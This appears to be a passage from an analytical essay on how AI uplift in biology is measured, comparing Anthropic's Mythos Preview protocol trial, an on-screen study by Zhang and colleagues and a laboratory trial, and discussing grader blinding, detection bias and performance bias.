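Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than an internet-only group of six. The groups are too small for fine comparisons. For example, people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people in the earlier trial made with the older Opus 4.5, though the earlier trial gave them four days instead of three. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, but no group came close to that.

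Anthropic's account of the trial does not state whether the graders knew which group had written each protocol. Even with a checklist, a grader may have to decide whether a vague instruction would fail. Graders who knew the group could be more lenient towards one, which would overstate the danger if they favoured the AI group and understate it if they favoured the controls.

As with the safety raters discussed earlier, hiding the labels might not be enough, because AI use shows in people's writing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average, and the share containing step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher.

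In some evaluations, graders can't be blinded because they have to judge the AI's contribution. In another part of the Mythos Preview assessment, ten biologists, all with access to the model, wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic was looking for a plan that graders considered both workable and substantially improved by the model, and the graders found none. There was no control group, so the graders had to imagine what each biologist would have written without the model, much as METR's developers had to imagine how long their own work would have taken without AI.

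These judgements matter to decisions about releasing models. According to a review by MCNAIR, most of Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risk from a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, depended on experts and non-experts probing the model and finding its advice inadequate.

### Why plans and laboratory results can differ without bias

Plan scores suggest that recent AI helps a lot, while the laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit. We would expect this pattern if knowing the treatment inflates subjective scores, but the trials differ in so many other ways that the contrast is weak evidence of bias.

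Zhang and colleagues tested biological knowledge on screen but scored much of it objectively, which makes their study a useful check. Five of the eight task sets had only questions with fixed options, so scorers had nothing to interpret. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28% and those without it scored 5%. Across all tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (2.63 to 6.87).

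| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory success in three core tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on screen, often against an answer key | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 6 to 12 PhD biologists per group | Critical failures in written protocols | Significantly fewer than with the internet alone |

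On-screen tasks can therefore show a large benefit even when the grading isn't lenient. The important difference may be between answering questions and doing laboratory work, rather than between subjective and objective outcomes. A chatbot can supply missing facts more easily than manual skill, and Anthropic cautions that even a perfect written protocol would leave a significant gap between describing the procedure and carrying it out.

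The on-screen result could still include performance bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations may have affected it. Most participants doing the written tasks were paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers, so those without AI may have given up sooner. Assignment was also only partly random. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked under only one condition. These weaknesses could affect how participants performed, but not how a fixed-option question was marked.

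In this study, people with AI were more confident throughout and more accurate on most tasks. Both groups were overconfident, but when participants claimed complete certainty, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. People who know they have AI help therefore don't always form beliefs that the objective results contradict.

The trials also differ in their models and participants. Active Site tested models from mid-2025, while the Mythos Preview trial used a much stronger model in 2026. PhD biologists know what to ask and may spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow. Novices may not make full use of even a good model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image to it, though neither uploading more images nor using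 the models more predicted success in growing cells.

A single trial could separate these explanations by having participants with and without AI write a plan and then try to carry it out in the laboratory. Blinded and unblinded graders would both score the plans, and a difference between their scores would measure detection bias. If the blinded graders also preferred the plans written with AI but both groups did equally well in the laboratory, the cause would more likely be the gap between writing a plan and carrying it out.
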